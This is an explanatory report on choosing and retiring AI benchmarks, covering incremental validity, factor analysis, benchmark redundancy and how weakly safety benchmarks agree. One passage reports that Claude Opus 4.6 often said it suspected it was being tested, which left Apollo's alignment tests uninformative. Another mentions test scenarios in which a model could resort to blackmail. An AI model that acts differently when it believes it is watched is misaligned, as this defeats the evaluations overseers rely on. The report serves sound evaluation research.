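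Keeping a list of rejected metrics takes little effort and makes one kind of cherry-picking easier to catch. If a developer considered six tests of deception and used two, an outside reviewer can ask about the other four. But the list needs dates, because a developer might have rejected a test for being poorly designed or because the model did badly on it, and only a record made before the test was run can show which.

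NIST has since drafted two more detailed guides. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft whose first stage is to define an evaluation's objectives and select benchmarks to match. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method for organisations that want to build assessments around their own objectives. Public comment closed in March for the first draft and in October for the second.

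The International Network's best practice for third-party evaluators who use existing benchmarks is to survey what is available and write down what they expect each benchmark to measure. They should then read some of each benchmark's questions, check whether leading models already score too high for the benchmark to separate them, and consider whether models may have trained on it. They should also compare it with existing tests of similar things and estimate how much labour and computing power it will need.

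An evaluator who followed all these steps would avoid many useless tests. But the steps are mostly about whether each benchmark is good, and only the comparison with similar tests directly addresses whether it adds information. The network refers readers to Mougan and colleagues on the harder problem of which tests to drop when money runs out, and says the question remains open. It had already listed the question as open in February 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

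UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation and security. INESIA advises evaluators to first establish what decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. They should then run lightweight tests to find out whether there is anything to investigate in more depth, and state the limits of their work when they report it.

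In the example of the 1% limit, following INESIA's advice would rule out the duplicate test before anyone paid for it. The advice is harder to follow when the evaluator doesn't know the decision-maker's limit. If a developer says only that it will "consider" the results, an outsider can't work out in advance whether a test could affect the decision. Evaluators could ask for the limit in writing before they agree to do the work.

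### Does anyone follow it?

Most of the official advice is too recent for anyone to have studied its effects, so the evidence comes from individual cases. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain why their results showed a model was safe. The scores often looked high, particularly on biological threats. A company that had decided beforehand which scores would stop a release could have answered this criticism by publishing those thresholds.

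Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and judged that more of the same tests wouldn't help. It found no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often said that it thought it was being tested. Apollo therefore didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments", according to a passage quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. The article describes Apollo as effectively unable to do its job. That seems unfair, because a clean result from tests the model had recognised would have misled readers, and Apollo was right not to offer one. But someone still needed to do the further experiments or explain why the release could go ahead without them.

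Some of the other evaluations in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* (2026) had stopped being informative. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* points out that in one, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up on a task with a threshold of 100-fold. Anthropic could no longer use such tests to rule out a dangerous level of skill at AI research, and relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 people. Those people worked for the company that wanted to release the model, though the survey may have been the best evidence available. An outside evaluator with a harder test would have added far more information than one who repeated the old test or surveyed another 16 employees.

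*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* draws a sensible rule from this episode. Before running a set of tests for a capability, a company should ask whether a model that passed them all would have that capability. If so, the company should accept the result when a model passes; otherwise, it needs better tests.

Three months later, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 for skills related to biological and chemical weapons and AI research, and for the risk of serious misalignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that the model's capabilities didn't exceed those of the company's most capable model. If the tests show that the new model is also no more dangerous, Anthropic can rely on its earlier assessment of the stronger one. That assessment then has to support both releases, so an outside evaluator with time for only one model would probably learn more by testing the stronger one.

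## How much do existing AI benchmarks repeat one another?

A second test adds little if it misses the same dangerous models as the first. Researchers rarely know which models those are, but they can check whether two tests rank models in the same order. On that evidence, most benchmarks of general ability repeat one another heavily. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, however, often give conflicting results.

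### What a second test adds to a prediction

Incremental validity is how much a new measurement improves prediction when added to those already in use. Psychologists usually report it as a change in R², the share of variation in an outcome that a set of tests explains.

Suppose a government institute wants to predict how much different AI models would help novices in a supervised laboratory study. It already has a biology quiz, and someone offers it a set of troubleshooting exercises. Let a be the correlation between a model's quiz score and the help it gives, b the correlation between its exercise score and that help, and c the correlation between the quiz and the exercises. Together, the two tests explain

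R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

If a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, the quiz alone explains 0.36 of the variation and the exercises alone explain 0.25. How much the exercises add to the quiz depends on c.

| Correlation between the tests (c) | R² with both tests | Added by the exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

Subtracting a² from the formula leaves (b − ac)² / (1 − c²), which is easier to interpret. The product ac is the correlation the exercises would have with the outcome if they were related to it only through the quiz. The exercises add something beyond the quiz only when b differs from ac.

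A test can be useful even when it overlaps heavily with another. If c were 0.9 and b only 0.3, the exercises would add 0.30, far more than the 0.09 they explain alone. This can happen when the exercises mostly measure something irrelevant that also affects the quiz, such as reading ability. The institute could then use the exercises to correct the quiz scores for it.

Small samples make any new test look useful. With 20 models, a test that produced random numbers would raise R² by about 0.04 on average in this example. A fairer check is to fit the prediction on some models and see whether adding the new test improves predictions for the others.

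### One ability behind most capability scores

Factor analysis looks for hidden traits that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Psychologists developed it for human intelligence tests, and AI models' scores show a similar pattern across tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that in 2024 Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between 12 tests across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

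Zhu's own analysis covered the 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks of a public leaderboard from July 2026. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The strongest factor accounted for about 75% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and it closely tracked the models' release dates. Removing the effect of release date lowered that share to about 60%, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found a similar factor in 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning problems. That factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation and partly tracked model size. Adjusting for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

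Newer and larger models are better at most things, so scores on any two tests will tend to correlate when the sample runs from old, small models to new, large ones. These overall correlations probably overstate how closely scores correlate among models of the same age, which is what a customer choosing between two models released this month needs to know.

The number of abilities researchers find also depends on their methods. Zhu reviews earlier studies that found three factors in one set of models and eight in another. When Kearns rescaled the scores to allow for floors and ceilings, the one dominant factor became two large ones, which accounted for 41% and 37% of the shared variation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single number for each model predicts most benchmark scores well, but cites an analysis that found a second component. The analyst called it "Claudiness"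 because Anthropic's Claude models are often strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

Zhu also predicted scores on four benchmarks of professional work and tool use from the other tests on the leaderboard. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. The gain disappeared with another family of statistical methods. Even if the gain is real, it shows only that the other tests contain more than one kind of information. As Zhu acknowledges, it doesn't show whether the professional benchmarks add anything to those tests.

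Overlap between benchmarks can distort rankings. The Open LLM Leaderboard reported six scores for each of 4,576 models, and Sha and Zhao estimated in *BenchScope* (2026) that these carried about as much independent information as 1.7 unrelated tests. They split the variation in scores into independent directions, squared each direction's share of the total variation, and divided 1 by the sum of the squares. For six tests, the result can range from 1 if they are identical to 6 if they are unrelated and have equal spread.

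Scores on BBH and MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam, had a correlation of 0.96, so an average of the six scores counted nearly the same result twice. Dropping MMLU-Pro moved the top model down to fourth place. Covering many topics doesn't prevent this repetition. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, from biology to economics, but the average correlation between them was 0.95. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) found similar double counting in a suite of 12 benchmarks, where two benchmarks measured pointing at objects, giving that skill twice the weight of reasoning about space in videos.

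*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that only 12 of 54 benchmarks in a collection for testing AI agents add independent information. The researchers picked benchmarks one at a time, always taking the one least related to those already picked. After 12 picks, every remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of those 12.

That is a useful way to shorten a list, but a correlation of 0.7 is a loose definition of repetition, since it leaves about half the variation in one test unexplained by the other (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). The method also favours noisy tests, because random error lowers their correlations with other tests. If two tests measured exactly the same ability, but random error made up half the variation in one and a fifth in the other, their correlation would be only about 0.63, so both could stay on the list.

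### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. The title is their term for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated those scores with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. In these examples, a higher safety benchmark score means a safer model.

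| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
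| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. A developer could therefore raise its score on ETHICS, one of these safety benchmarks, just by training a bigger model, and shouldn't advertise that increase as a safety advance.

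Ren and colleagues considered the weapons test much less open to this abuse, because more capable models do worse on it. But for someone deciding whether to run the test, a correlation of −0.88 with general capability is as much overlap as +0.88, because either would let them predict a model's rank fairly well without running it. The test is more useful when a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, because success would make the score differ from the one predicted by the model's general capability.

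*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as with one another, which fits the evidence for one general ability. Safety benchmarks were much less consistent. The correlation between two tests of bias, or between two tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, was often near or below zero. Some of these tests may be poor, or "bias" may cover several unrelated things, and correlations can't show which explanation is right.

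The way benchmarks were scored predicted how closely two of them agreed better than their subjects did. Tests in which an AI model graded written answers agreed especially closely, possibly in part because their graders make similar mistakes.

Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model could get this wrong because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

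Benchmarks for AI agents can also rank the same model very differently. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three of these benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B got the best score on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The same model got the worst score on part of R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise safe and unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, and it correctly identified only 4% of the harmless records. A developer couldn't use one test in place of the other, though both may be valid.

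AgentHarm and this part of R-Judge had a correlation of +0.02 across 18 models. An early sample of seven models had shown a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. As a rough guide, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.75 to be distinguishable from chance with seven models, 0.44 with 20 and 0.28 with 50.

Wang and colleagues also tested incremental validity. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, they found that none of the three safety benchmarks clearly helped to predict how well agents completed ordinary retail tasks. But with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. AgentHarm did track a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, with an adjusted correlation of 0.72. This is unsurprising, because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests.

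### A review of 445 benchmarks

Many benchmarks overlap or disagree because their creators never established what the tests measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. They searched about 46,000 papers by keyword and used an AI model to help screen the results. A team of 29 experts then chose and assessed the final set.

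Only 35% of the papers compared their new benchmark with others on a similar subject, so most did not show what theirs added. About four in ten benchmarks reused data from older ones, which builds in some overlap. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness".

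These percentages are rough. When two experts assessed the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out the private tests that developers and evaluators use for some of the most serious risks.

Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should define what they want to measure and test its parts separately. They should check whether anything else affects the score, such as having to answer in a particular format. The questions should be a representative sample of the subject. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses convenient numbers, so a model that scores well on it may do worse with awkward ones. Authors who reuse old questions should explain what they changed and report how models score on both versions.

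### What correlations miss

The correlation between two benchmarks can depend on which models are included. Across the whole Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about +0.5 between MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Among 188 better-known models, the correlation was −0.64. The leaderboard's six scores also carried more independent information among the very best models than among those just below them, so a test that looks redundant overall may still help distinguish the best models from one another.

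Tests that rank current models the same way can also disagree about the next one. Suppose a quiz about pathogens and a set of practical laboratory problems have always ranked models in the same order. A developer then removes textbook facts about pathogens from its new model but leaves its practical skill intact. An evaluator who had dropped the practical problems to save money would wrongly conclude from the quiz alone that the model was safe.

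A single dangerous failure barely affects the correlation between two tests. If two tests put 99 models in the same order, but one ranks the hundredth model safest and the other ranks it most dangerous, their rank correlation is still 0.94. By the usual standards one of these tests is redundant, but dropping it could mean missing the most dangerous model.

Two tests with related scores can both be worth running, because developers could exploit the absence of one. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more dangerous requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a score on one kind of test partly predicts the other. But if evaluators tested only the refusal of dangerous requests, a developer could get full marks with a model that refused everything.

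The biggest difficulty is that the formula requires an outcome, and for serious risks there is often none to measure. Catastrophes are rare, and if a test works, the developer may hold back the model that would have caused the harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that harm depends on users and circumstances as well as on the model. Researchers therefore use substitutes. Zhu predicted results on other benchmarks, while Wang and colleagues used retail tasks, jailbreaks and fictional scenarios in which a model could resort to blackmail. A controlled study of novices would be closer to the real risk, but is expensive and can cover only a few models.

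Without a measured outcome, a team knows c but not a or b, so it can't tell how much a test adds. In the laboratory example, a test with a correlation of 0.9 could add either 0.01 or 0.30.

### Adding and retiring a benchmark

A team that is offered a new benchmark can still learn a lot from a fairly cheap comparison.

1. Before looking at any scores, write down the risk or ability the benchmark should measure, the decision it could affect, and how much improvement would justify its cost.
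2. Check the benchmark on its own. Run it twice to see how much the scores vary. If grading is automatic, compare a representative sample of grades with human judgements, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises. Then try a trivial strategy. On R-Judge, answering "unsafe" every time earns a score of 0.69, which beats five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues scored.
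3. Run it on at least 20 models, and preferably 50, from several developers. Include the newest models and, if possible, one with some dangerous knowledge removed. Desai and colleagues have published their data, so a small team could run the new benchmark on some of their models and compare the results with existing scores.
4. Correlate the results with tests of the same thing, tests of other things, a general capability score, and tests with the same scoring method. Repeat this for models of similar age.
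5. If there is a believable outcome measure, calculate how much the benchmark improves predictions for models that the team didn't use to fit them. Otherwise, predict the new scores from the old tests and read the answers of the models that differ most from the prediction.

The strongest reason to add a benchmark is that it improves predictions of a real outcome. If the team has no outcome data to check against, it could accept a benchmark whose scores are repeatable and can't be predicted from existing tests, provided that experts can explain why the difference matters for the risk. Exposing a serious failure that every existing test missed is also enough reason to add a benchmark, however closely its scores correlate with theirs, if the team confirms the failure by hand.

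A benchmark that only repeats an old one may still be a good replacement if it is cheaper, harder or less likely to have leaked into training data. A team might also keep both. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) points out that redundancy isn't a sign of low quality and can make results less noisy. Averaging two equally noisy tests of the same ability reduces the random error by about 30% if their errors are independent. The team should then count the pair as one test in any overall average.

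A team can retire an old capability benchmark when the leading models all score near the maximum, or when a cheaper test gives the same ranking, both across all models and among the strongest ones. A 2026 study that Zhu cites found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, meaning that top models' scores had bunched near the maximum, and that older benchmarks were more likely to be. Before dropping the old benchmark, the team should run both it and the replacement on the same models so that new results can be compared with old ones.

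Safety tests need more caution. If every model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the scores don't vary and can't correlate with anything, but a failure by the next model would be alarming. The team can leave such a test out of its averages and still run a sample of the questions on each new model. The sample has to be large enough to catch rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 100, the team needs about 300 random questions to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.
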